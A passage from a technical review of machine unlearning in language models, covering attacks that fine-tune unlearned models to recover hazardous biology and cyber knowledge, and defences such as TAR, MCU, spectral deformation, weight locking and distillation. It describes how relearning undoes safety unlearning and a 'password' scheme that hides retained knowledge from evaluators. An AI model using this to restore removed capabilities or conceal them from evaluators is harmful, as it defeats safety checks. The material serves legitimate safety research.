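The outcome also depends on how the model learned the facts. Random birthdays appear in no pretraining corpus, so Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on them first. These are the cleanest facts for this test because a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth group after training on the other four. When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays in the usual way, without freezing any layers, RMU still left most of them recoverable. For gradient difference and wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, which may be little better than guessing. An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays were recoverable after these two methods as well,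 but a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover duplicate names in the dataset, and removing the duplicates changed the result.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. But the birthdays were also random, unlike most of what a model learns in pretraining, and a single dataset can't show whether the fine-tuning or the randomness mattered. TOFU's biographies are also invented and taught through fine-tuning, so in either case Chen and colleagues' TOFU figures may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology learned in pretraining.

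### Matching the outputs of an oracle

The usual losses may train the model toward the wrong outputs. A model that had never learned Korean would not be expected to have a loss as high as 35 on it, so a more realistic target might remove more of the capability. Lee and colleagues used the best target available, the next-token probabilities of the English-only oracle. They trained their bilingual model to match these on both Korean and English text by minimising the KL divergence. Developers rarely have an oracle, so these conditions were unusually favourable.

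The training was also extensive, with a full pass over the pretraining data at the peak learning rate of pretraining, and the divergence fell close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a second network of the same design in the same way, but started it from random weights. The oracle and its two students then had nearly identical outputs, although the first student could process Korean before this training.

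They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean in the original corpus. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each stage. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that had started from random weights learned at close to the oracle's speed. The same pattern appeared in the arithmetic set-up, which used larger models of 300 million weights.

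The capability may remain recoverable because the loss depends only on the student's outputs. For each token, the correction to the student's score is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the oracle's. Once the probabilities agree, the correction is zero and the loss stops changing the weights. Any part of the old Korean computation that no longer affects the outputs can therefore stay in place, although the training program also shrank the weights slightly at each step. The randomly initialised student started without this computation.

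This is strong evidence against relying on outputs alone. The two students gave nearly the same outputs on this text, so a loss calculated from those outputs would be nearly the same for both, yet one had a large head start in learning Korean. A better target wouldn't have helped, because the students were already trained to match the oracle's outputs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about other objectives. RMU acts on activations and pruning directly on weights, so neither has to stop when the outputs match. The case against RMU rests on other experiments, including Deeb and Roger's. The experiment also used small models and easy test cases. The success of the randomly initialized student doesn't show what happens when the teacher is an imperfectly unlearned model, whose outputs may still contain traces of the capability.

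### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation of how a model's behaviour could change while the old computation survives. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they argued that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small change on top of an existing capability that alters what the model does with it.

Researchers studied small networks on tasks simple enough to inspect. They trained one network to count a letter in a string, almost always *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning example contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. It seems to have done this. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the network got better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*. They could also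 read the number of *a*'s from its intermediate layers with a simple linear formula.

Jain and colleagues then turned to models that write short stories to order. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again. In one version, 12 per cent of the stories had a twist after the first fine-tuning, the same as for a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of the second fine-tuning, the share was 56 per cent, against 31 for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44, and after 3,000 they were 75 and 81. The percentages are noisy (another model went from 88 to 50 between steps 30 and 300), so the size of the model's early lead is less certain than its existence.

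Even in these small networks, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation, rather than just adding a wrapper, when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut. Jain and colleagues also limited their claim to fine-tuning at learning rates often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. But Lee and colleagues' student relearned Korean quickly even though its oracle matching had started at the full pretraining rate, so low learning rates can't be the only reason that capabilities survive.

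### Recovery from loosely related text

If unlearning only hides knowledge, training on a small part of that knowledge, or on similar material, might restore the rest. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* tested this with public information. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, found online articles related to 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model use them to write paragraphs of general background that did not directly answer the test questions. They then asked each model 70 questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27. Fine-tuning it on the background paragraphs raised the average to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. A language model's grade is a rough measure of whether an answer is correct, but grading error is unlikely to explain a change this large.

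A toy experiment in the same paper suggests how such recovery can work. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then trained it to unlearn the strings until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony". The model again became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony", even though the new training text never contained "Mark". When the pair had originally occurred seven times, 8 per cent of completions contained it after 7 steps of relearning, and all of them did after 17. No completions contained the pair when it had originally occurred only once.

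Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it. In the toy experiment, this apparently left the link between the two names in place, so restoring the first name helped restore the second. How often the pair returned also depended on the text. English text ending in "Anthony" always restored the pair, while a list of women's names did so 20 per cent of the time and gibberish 9 per cent.

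RMU was a partial exception. Fine-tuning easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could not get it to complete sentences well. Their attack also worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

Researchers disagree about what makes a text "related". The Carnegie Mellon results seem to suggest that subject matter does, as did results from BLUR, a benchmark that compared text on the forgotten subject with text on neighbouring subjects and with filler. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, researchers at Yonsei University object that BLUR's texts differed in length, so one pass over a longer text meant more training. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the differences disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages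 about Harry Potter. Taking the best of several noisy scores may narrow such gaps artificially, although a real attacker would do the same.

The Yonsei researchers think that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their subject in restoring forgotten knowledge. In their main test, they used TOFU questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets. The first set asked other questions about the same authors and included their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while the second restored them within a few updates.

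The researchers' explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the wrong words. Each answer was a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name, and unlearning raised the loss on the phrase more than on the name. Training on other authors brought the stock phrases back, and the forgotten names came with them. When the researchers reworded the target questions in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both parts, and after 50 unlearning steps the same attack recovered nothing.

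The rewording test is good evidence that form matters in TOFU. But TOFU's questions follow rigid templates, and its facts enter the model through fine-tuning. Neither is true of virology knowledge a model learned from papers, so the remedy may not work there.

The two accounts also fit some of the same evidence. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, although the Japanese text ended in "Anthony", like the English text, it restored the pair only 9 per cent of the time, no more often than gibberish did. The facts Deeb and Roger recovered had the same multiple-choice format as the facts they trained on, so a shared format may have helped there too. Neither account easily explains why school mathematics restored most of an RMU model's biology score in the forum project, or why retain data alone is sometimes enough to restore a capability.

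### The inhibitor hypothesis

A more general explanation is that unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) calls this a context-dependent inhibitor, which suppresses the answer when the input resembles the forget set. If one inhibitor covers the whole set, fine-tuning on any part of the set disables it, and the model can answer questions about the rest again, which is what Deeb and Roger saw.

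To test the idea, Qian and colleagues designed a procedure that should create several inhibitors. They split the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. First they unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C. Then they unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally they unlearn all three. With *k* parts *F*₁ to *F*ₖ and a retain set *R*, stage *i* is

*θ*ᵢ = *U*(*θ*ᵢ₋₁, *F*₁ ∪ … ∪ *F*ᵢ, *R* ∪ *F*ᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₖ),

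where *U* is any unlearning method, followed in the brackets by the weights it starts from, the data to forget and the data to keep.

An inhibitor from the first stage can cover only A, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. The second stage may add one that covers A and B, and the third may add one that covers all three. An attacker who fine-tunes on C would disable only the last inhibitor, so the hypothesis predicts that A and B will stay mostly suppressed. Fine-tuning on A would disable every inhibitor, so B and C should return.

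Qian and colleagues found a one-way barrier to relearning in a toy problem where a simple classifier had to unlearn two groups of points, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93 per cent. After layered unlearning, relearning B brought accuracy on A back to only 30 per cent, but relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96 per cent.

They then applied three-part layering to RMU on a language model with 7 billion weights, Zephyr-7B. The attacker fine-tuned it either on multiple-choice questions from one part of WMDP or on the corresponding raw text. Accuracy on the other parts, in per cent, was:

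| Relearned part | Tested part | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

With questions, relearning C left accuracy on A at 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Layering gave no protection in the opposite direction, and relearning A restored C slightly more than it did after ordinary RMU. When Qian and colleagues layered SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent, the protection was weaker but more even between the two directions.

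The one-way pattern is a fairly specific prediction, so this result is better evidence than another demonstration that relearning is easy. It isn't conclusive. Part A goes through three rounds of unlearning and part C through one, so some of A's resistance may come from the extra training. Qian and colleagues maintain that ordinary unlearning doesn't reach the same solutions however long it runs. They also did not locate an inhibitor inside Zephyr-7B. The closest they came was in a one-layer toy network. They transplanted the attention weights, which control how the network combines information from different positions in the text, from a layered model into an ordinary unlearned one. After that model relearned A, its accuracy on B was 55 per cent, compared with 78 without the transplant.

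Layering needs careful tuning at each stage, and the model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, which becomes harder as the number of parts grows. The barrier was also weaker against raw text, which raised recovery of A from 31 to 44 per cent when the attacker relearned B. Most attackers would find documents on a subject more easily than a set of exam questions about it, so the raw-text columns are the better guide to how much protection layering gives.

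## Post-hoc methods built to survive relearning

Qian and colleagues' layering keeps the usual unlearning losses but changes the order in which the model loses each part of the forget set. Other methods change what the training acts on. Some look for weights where nearby weights also lack the capability, or simulate the relearning attack during training. Others push the weights far from the original ones, or direct the changes into parts of the network's activity that fine-tuning restores slowly. Still others leave the knowledge in place and make the model hard to train.

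### Flattening the loss and rehearsing the attack

Ordinary unlearning lowers its loss at one point, the weights that the developer releases. An attacker starts there and moves away. If the capability returns a short distance from the released weights, a few updates are enough to restore it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a general training technique that Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied to unlearning in 2025. It aims to make the unlearning hold throughout a small neighbourhood:

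loss = (highest forget loss at any *θ* + *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ*) + *α* × (retain loss at *θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *δ* for a small change to them and *ρ* for the size of the neighbourhood. At each step, the training program moves the weights a distance *ρ* in the direction that seems to undo the unlearning fastest. It calculates the correction needed there, then applies it to the weights as they were before the move. If this works, the loss around the released weights is flat, and an attacker has to change them more before the capability returns.

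However, flattening the loss also lets an attacker take larger training steps, because training becomes unstable when the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss.

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, brings the attacker into the training. The developer starts with a model that another method has already unlearned. The program repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and checks how uncertain the attacked version is about the forget text. If *A*(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, then

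loss = −(average uncertainty of *A*(*θ*) on forget text) + *λ* × (distance of activations from those of the starting model).

The second term keeps the model from collapsing. To calculate exactly how a change in *θ* alters *A*(*θ*), the program would have to trace the change through every step of the simulated attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR uses an approximation that skips this tracing. The developer also has to decide which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker may use others.

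### Nine defences at two learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested SAM and TAR alongside older methods in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They used models that other groups had trained and published, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the results. Of the ten earlier defences they compared, nine were post-hoc methods applied to Llama models with 8 billion weights. The tenth was a model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data, and it resisted relearning longer than the other nine.

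The attack fine-tuned all the weights, using six questions per step and at most 510 steps. Rosati and colleagues ran the attack three times at each of five learning rates. They stopped a run when the model scored above 60 per cent on held-out WMDP biology questions, or when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so doubling it indicates that the attack has damaged the model.

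The table gives the average number of steps at the lowest and highest learning rates. Three of its methods are new here. ELM trains a model to respond as if it knew nothing about the subject. RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text towards noise, and RR turns them away from their original direction.

| Method | Score before attack (%) | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
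| No defence | 48 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| RR | 25 | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | 26 | 510 (reached 56%) | 23 |
| SimNPO | 34 | 510 (reached 50%) | 30 |
| RepNoise | 33 | 510 (reached 47%) | 33 |
| NPO | 28 | 510 (reached 51%) | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23 | 510 (reached 44%) | 50 |
| NPO with SAM | 28 | 510 (reached 46%) | 63 |
| TAR | 29 | 510 (reached 31%) | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences kept the model below 60 per cent for the whole attack, and with TAR its score rose by only about 2 points. At the highest rate, all nine failed within 66 steps, after the attacker had used fewer than 400 questions. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have thought most of these methods worked.

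The highest learning rate isn't always best for the attacker. Against NPO with SAM, relearning took 43 steps at a rate of 0.00001, compared with 63 at the highest rate. Plain NPO took 40 steps at 0.00001, so flattening the loss with SAM gained the defender about three steps, too few to mean much with three runs. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also found that SAM's benefits were inconsistent and often came with some loss of general ability.

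TAR did better than most of the others on WMDP but gave almost no protection in a second test. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful questions and answers until more than 60 per cent of their replies were harmful. At the highest learning rate, this took 46 steps for a TAR model and 40 for an undefended one. At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still just under the threshold after more than 2,500 steps.

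The WMDP attack trained models on 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions and tested them on the other 255. Some of these questions draw on the same facts, and all have the same format. The undefended model, which had no unlearning to reverse, rose from 48 per cent before the attack to more than 60 per cent after ten steps. The attack must therefore have taught it something, perhaps a few shared facts or how to handle this kind of question. Part of the rise in the unlearned models probably has the same source. The comparison shows that none of the nine methods stops an attacker from quickly reaching a high score, but it doesn't measure how much old knowledge each method had left in the weights.

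### Moving the weights far from the original

Recovery is easier to distinguish from new learning when the attack uses none of the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran such an attack on small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. With these classifiers, researchers can list exactly which pictures the model should forget, and retraining from scratch without them takes little enough compute to be practical.

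Siddiqui and colleagues ran their main experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They trained the network on all the pictures, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes, which a network usually gets right only if it has trained on those very pictures. A network will recognise a typical picture of an airplane even if it has never seen that picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures can't show whether it has forgotten them. The network they retrained without the 500 airplanes classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly.

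Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to about 50 per cent, close to the retrained network's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on only the retain set, which contained none of those airplanes. Accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent for some methods but stayed at about 50 per cent for the retrained network. The retain set therefore couldn't have taught the networks to classify these airplanes, so the unlearned networks must have kept something from their original training.

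The methods that failed in this way included SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones, and Circuit Breakers (called RR in the Llama comparison). Assigning random labels to the forgotten pictures also failed. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, the retrained network's accuracy on them stayed very low, while many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100 per cent. The results were similar with a larger network and with a collection of 100 classes. Adding TAR to an already unlearned network did not make it more resistant to relearning.

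Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain pictures with test pictures that the network had never trained on, especially if the attack included few or no forgotten pictures. This suggests that retraining on old training data helps restore what the network learned alongside it.

Siddiqui and colleagues then measured the straight-line distance between each network's weights before and after unlearning, to see what distinguished the resistant networks from the others. Methods that resisted relearning better had generally moved the weights farther, and the worst had moved them only a little. The researchers also tested networks at points along the line between the two sets of weights. Accuracy fell sharply between the original network and the retrained one, so the two were in separate low-loss regions. There was no such drop between the original and the SCRUB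 network. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than this drop in accuracy did.

They used this finding to design three remedies:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, to create a barrier between them.

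The first two methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones. The third was less effective, and it moved the weights a relatively short distance despite creating a large barrier. But the methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

The experiment is strong evidence that an unlearned network can match the retrained one before an attack and still contain the forgotten material. The remedies may be harder to transfer to language models. The unlearning phase took 100 passes over the data, against 300 for the original training, and developers of large language models would not want to repeat a third of pretraining. The forgotten airplanes are also isolated items that the network had to memorise, so they are more like random birthdays than skill in virology.

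Distance alone doesn't seem to explain resistance in language models either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, how far unlearning moved the weights predicted recovery much less well than a measure of which weights changed. Rosati and colleagues also describe gradient ascent methods designed to increase distance as ineffective. Large changes to weights that hardly affect the capability would leave it intact. Adding noise and then retraining may work because the noise damages memorised details and retraining on the retain set rebuilds only what its examples support. Lee and colleagues use a similar combination for language models, with distillation instead of ordinary fine-tuning.

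### Changing the directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues asked which parts of a language model's activations change during unlearning and which change back during relearning. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while each of the remaining directions, the minor components, accounted for little.

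Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components. A relearning attack then reversed these changes, often by more than 90 per cent, but reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of training, in which the share of the change that an attack reverses along component *k* is roughly

1 − exp(−*c* *σ*ₖ² *T*),

where *σ*ₖ² is the variance along that component, *T* is the number of attack steps and *c* is a constant. As an invented example, suppose that an attack reverses 90 per cent of the change along a dominant component in 10 steps. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse about 2 per cent in those 10 steps and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90 per cent.

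By this formula alone, changing minor components would only delay recovery, since every component returns if the attacker trains long enough. Xiao and colleagues also argue that an attacker's corrections along minor components tend to cancel out across a batch of examples, so even unlimited training might not reliably restore those components. Their argument treats the network as approximately linear, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

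Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Changing the directions that are easy to restore then has little effect on the loss. They combined it with a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction. They also tested it with CIR, an earlier method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

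For the attack, they used Deeb and Roger's test on forgotten questions that the attacker has not trained on. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. The other scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after | Biology, before attack | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
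| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

CIR accounted for most of the improvement. MCU made little difference alone but added a few points when combined with CIR. After the attack, the model with both scored close to chance on biology, and its score on MMLU, a general exam, was 64.5, compared with 65.1 for the original. These results are much better than those of the nine defences that Rosati and colleagues tested, although the attacks were different.

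Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, a measure that overstates MCU's contribution. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR narrowed the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of the narrowing came from a higher score before the attack, because the CIR model had started at 20.2 per cent, below chance. MCU lowered the score after the attack by only 5.6 points.

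A control experiment supports their account of why MCU helps. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 37.6 per cent, about the same as with CIR alone. But the method can be sensitive to its settings. On biology, leaving out the step that removes the average activation raised the score after the attack from 26.4 to 35.4 per cent, which was worse than not using MCU. The comparison also didn't include an oracle, so we can't tell from the scores how close the method comes to removal.

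Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, kept the standard losses and changed how each update alters the weights. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does the gradient *G*, which lists the correction for each weight. Common optimisers such as AdamW scale each entry of the matrix separately. Choi and colleagues instead split the gradient into independent directions,

*G* = *U* *Σ* *V*ᵀ,

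where *U* and *V* hold the directions and *Σ* holds their strengths. Their update is −*η* *U* *V*ᵀ, with *η* as the step size. It leaves out *Σ*, so the weights move equally far along every direction. If one direction in the gradient were a hundred times as strong as another, plain gradient descent would move the weights a hundred times as far along it. Calculating this split at every step would be too slow for a large model, so they used three existing optimisers that approximate it.

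Choi and colleagues tested relearning on the invented biographies of TOFU. After unlearning a tenth of the dataset, they fine-tuned each model on a random tenth of what it had forgotten. For all three losses they tried (gradient difference, NPO and RMU), the new updates led to lower extraction strength after the attack than AdamW did. With NPO, the model stayed close to an oracle throughout the attack. Staying close to an oracle is better evidence of removal than a low score alone, but the attack was small and the model had learned the biographies through fine-tuning. They also unlearned WMDP material but did not report a relearning attack on it.

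They suggest that their updates move the activations on forget text farther from the original, so an attacker would need more training to reverse the change. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason. Equalising the directions gives more weight to the weak ones, which may overlap with the minor components that relearning restores slowly. Under either explanation, an attacker who also changes optimisers might still succeed. Rosati and colleagues found that optimisers that take account of curvature or matrix structure, including one that Choi and colleagues use, easily undid earlier methods designed to resist training.

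### Making the model hard to train

Those methods are meant to alter what the model has stored. Rosati and colleagues' own defence, spectral deformation, instead makes the loss so steep in some directions that ordinary fine-tuning fails.

Each weight matrix also splits into directions with different strengths. The defender multiplies the largest strengths in a few layers by a large number, *α*, and adds a layer beside each one to cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same. But a small change to the altered weights now has an enormous effect, so the attacker must use tiny steps to keep training stable. In the earlier one-weight example, reducing the loss to a hundredth of its starting value took 22 updates with a step size of 0.1. If steepness elsewhere in a network forced the attacker to use a step size of one millionth, the same reduction would take about 2.3 million updates.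 If the steps are small enough, the computer's limited precision makes the updates ineffective.

The defence worked well against attackers who didn't adapt to it. With *α* set to 10,000 in five layers of an unlearned Llama model, every fine-tuning run at every learning rate doubled the model's perplexity, usually within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because an attacker wants a model that works. Smaller values of *α* protected the model less reliably and sometimes made fine-tuning faster.

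These experiments also show that a model's resistance to fine-tuning has little to do with whether a capability has been removed. Spectral deformation barely changed the model's WMDP score. When Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had never been through unlearning, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as an unlearned model given the same treatment. The treated model was therefore extremely hard to fine-tune but could still answer the hazardous questions. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

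Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on a broad class of defences that slow training by raising the largest singular values of the weight matrices. An attacker who knows enough about these defences can restore fast training with resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. The paper also shows that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, changing the weight matrices is the only way to make the loss arbitrarily steep without changing what the model does.

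They tested the defence on a model with 360 million weights. Undoing it required a model about four times as large when *α* was 100,000 and about ten times as large when *α* was 10 million. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Increasing the defender's multiplier a hundredfold therefore made the attacker's model about 2.5 times as large. An attacker still needs expertise and more computing power, but the defender can't easily keep increasing those requirements.

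Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, expect defences that rely on known symmetries of the weights to fail for a similar reason. These defences change the weights without changing the outputs, and an informed attacker can detect and reverse the change. Training a model to be hard to train is also difficult, because the defender must use optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation. Sakamoto and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that recognised handwritten digits, using gradient descent to look for weights that preserved the network's outputs but were far from the original or gave a sharply curved loss. None of their runs found such weights, though they knew how to construct them by hand. The test is limited because neither property directly measures resistance to fine-tuning.

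Their alternative, weight locking, makes a model require far more memory to train while keeping its answers nearly the same. A program running a network can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but during training it has to keep them until it calculates the corrections to the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues replace certain blocks of the model with much deeper and narrower ones that have about the same total number of weights. They train each new block to reproduce the old one's output, then train the new blocks together to match the original model's predictions.

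They define success by a locking factor *κ*. For any new task and level of performance,

(cost of adapting the locked model) ≥ *κ* × (cost of adapting the original model),

with cost measured in hours of processor time, including failed trials. This resembles the cost ratio used for removal, but the comparison is with the original model, which may have the capability in full, instead of an oracle. For simple fine-tuning, they show that *κ* grows at least in proportion to *d*/*r*, where *d* is the width of the model and *r* is the width of the narrow layers. This holds when the replaced blocks take up most of the memory and the locked model needs as many training examples as the original.

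To the extent that weight locking's protection comes from memory, the theorem on steepness does not apply to it. Sakamoto and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the lock worked, including some who tried to convert the deep blocks back into ordinary ones, and report that none made it possible again to adapt the model with few computing resources. They assume the attacker has much less computing power than is needed to pretrain an equivalent model or distil one from the locked model's outputs. They acknowledge that one group could pay to unlock the model and share it with everyone else.

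Spectral deformation and weight locking make all fine-tuning harder, for a hospital adapting a model to its records as well as for an attacker. Gradient sealing, the defence in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, is more selective because it targets the units a model would use to learn the forbidden material. It makes the inputs to these units strongly negative on forbidden text, which weakens their gradients. Other terms in its loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

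Its designers first checked whether they could predict which units later learning would use. They trained a copy of a two-billion-weight model on a few facts about invented authors, then trained the original on other facts about the same authors. The units that changed most in the copy also tended to change most in the original, with a rank correlation of 0.62. When they blocked learning through the top 10 per cent of units in each layer, the model's gain in extraction strength fell by 24 per cent. Blocking random units reduced it less. The prediction is therefore useful, but about three quarters of the learning continued elsewhere in the model. The experiment tested the idea behind sealing by blocking the gradients directly, and did not test the finished defence.

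The model in that experiment had never learned the facts, so its resistance couldn't have come from removing them. If a developer sealed a model that already had the capability, the sealing loss would likewise target the routes for future learning, and the model could retain the old knowledge even though its answers were suppressed.

### The password objection

Fabien Roger has warned that resistance to fine-tuning could conceal knowledge that is still available to anyone with a password. A developer could train a model to answer questions about virology only when the prompt contains the password, then make the model resistant to fine-tuning. An evaluator without the password would get no answers, even after fine-tuning the model, and might conclude that the knowledge was gone, although someone with the password could retrieve it with a single prompt.

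Spectral deformation makes this a real possibility. It preserves the model's outputs, so it would also preserve the response to the password. Restoring the capability by ordinary fine-tuning could then be many times harder than teaching it to an oracle, even though the model had lost nothing. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the unlearning would have failed completely.

An honest developer would not install a password, so the objection matters most when an evaluator cannot trust the developer. But a model can also have unintended ways around the suppression. In the forum project on WMDP, cancelling one direction in an RMU model's activations restored much of its biology score without any training. A defence that only slows training gives no reason to expect protection against such an intervention.

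A developer who only wants to stop outsiders from fine-tuning a model may still find resistance useful. Rosati and colleagues recommend their method for preventing accidents, such as a user removing a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless work. To support a claim of removal, an evaluator would also need to test for the capability by methods other than fine-tuning and find that the treated model behaves like an oracle in those tests too.

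## Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights

An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model starts from weights that once learned the capability, however much the developer has altered them. Lee and colleagues proposed releasing weights that never learned it. Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, unlearns the capability in an ordinary way, then trains a second network to imitate the unlearned one. In their oracle-matching experiment, a student that started from random weights had learned Korean about as slowly as its oracle teacher. The practical question was whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead.

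### How the procedure works

The developer first applies an unlearning method such as GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model. This requires only a small sample of text labelled as text to forget or text to keep. When the capability to remove was Korean, GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for 100 steps on batches of four documents, and the labelled text was less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

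The unlearned model becomes the teacher. The student is a network of the same design with random weights. The developer runs both over the original pretraining corpus, Korean pages included, and nobody has to label any of it. At each token, the training program compares the two networks' predictions and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = Σ *T*(*v*) ln(*T*(*v*)/*S*(*v*)).

The sum, which is again the KL divergence, runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to *v* as the next token.

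In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions instead of the next word in the document, which is the target in ordinary pretraining. Given Korean text, the MaxEnt teacher assigns almost equal probability to every word in the vocabulary, and the student learns to do the same. The student therefore learns very little from the text about which Korean word follows which.

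The teacher affects the student only through these probabilities. Suppose two teachers gave identical probabilities on every page, but one still knew Korean and suppressed it, while the other had never learned any. If their students started from the same random weights and saw the pages in the same order, they would receive the same corrections at every step and finish with identical weights. The student therefore can't learn anything from the teacher that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on this text.

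The argument is exact, but it rests on the demanding condition that the outputs carry no trace of the knowledge anywhere in the corpus, including on harmless pages where nobody thought to test for it. The student also processes the Korean pages. It doesn't learn to predict them, but it must at least learn to tell Korean from English so that it can guess evenly on the Korean.

### How well the students resisted relearning

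Lee and colleagues made teachers by applying each of the three unlearning methods to Korean and to arithmetic, and trained each student for as many steps as the original model's pretraining. They then attacked the teachers, the students and the oracles for 500 steps, again recording the attacker's best result across learning rates.

The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some students' relearning curves came close to the oracle's, which is what removal requires. The attack was strong enough to make this comparison informative. In an online discussion of the work, Lee and colleagues noted that even the oracle reached 50 per cent accuracy on the forbidden arithmetic. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 products to learn, and an attacker could teach many of them from scratch.

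In arithmetic, RMU removed less of the unwanted skill than MaxEnt did and damaged more of the wanted one. The model was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Before unlearning, it solved 87.5 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems. MaxEnt lowered these figures to 80 and 1.3 per cent, and RMU lowered them to 62 and 6.8 per cent. The student distilled from the RMU model still resisted relearning better than its teacher did, but it fell further short of the oracle than the other students.

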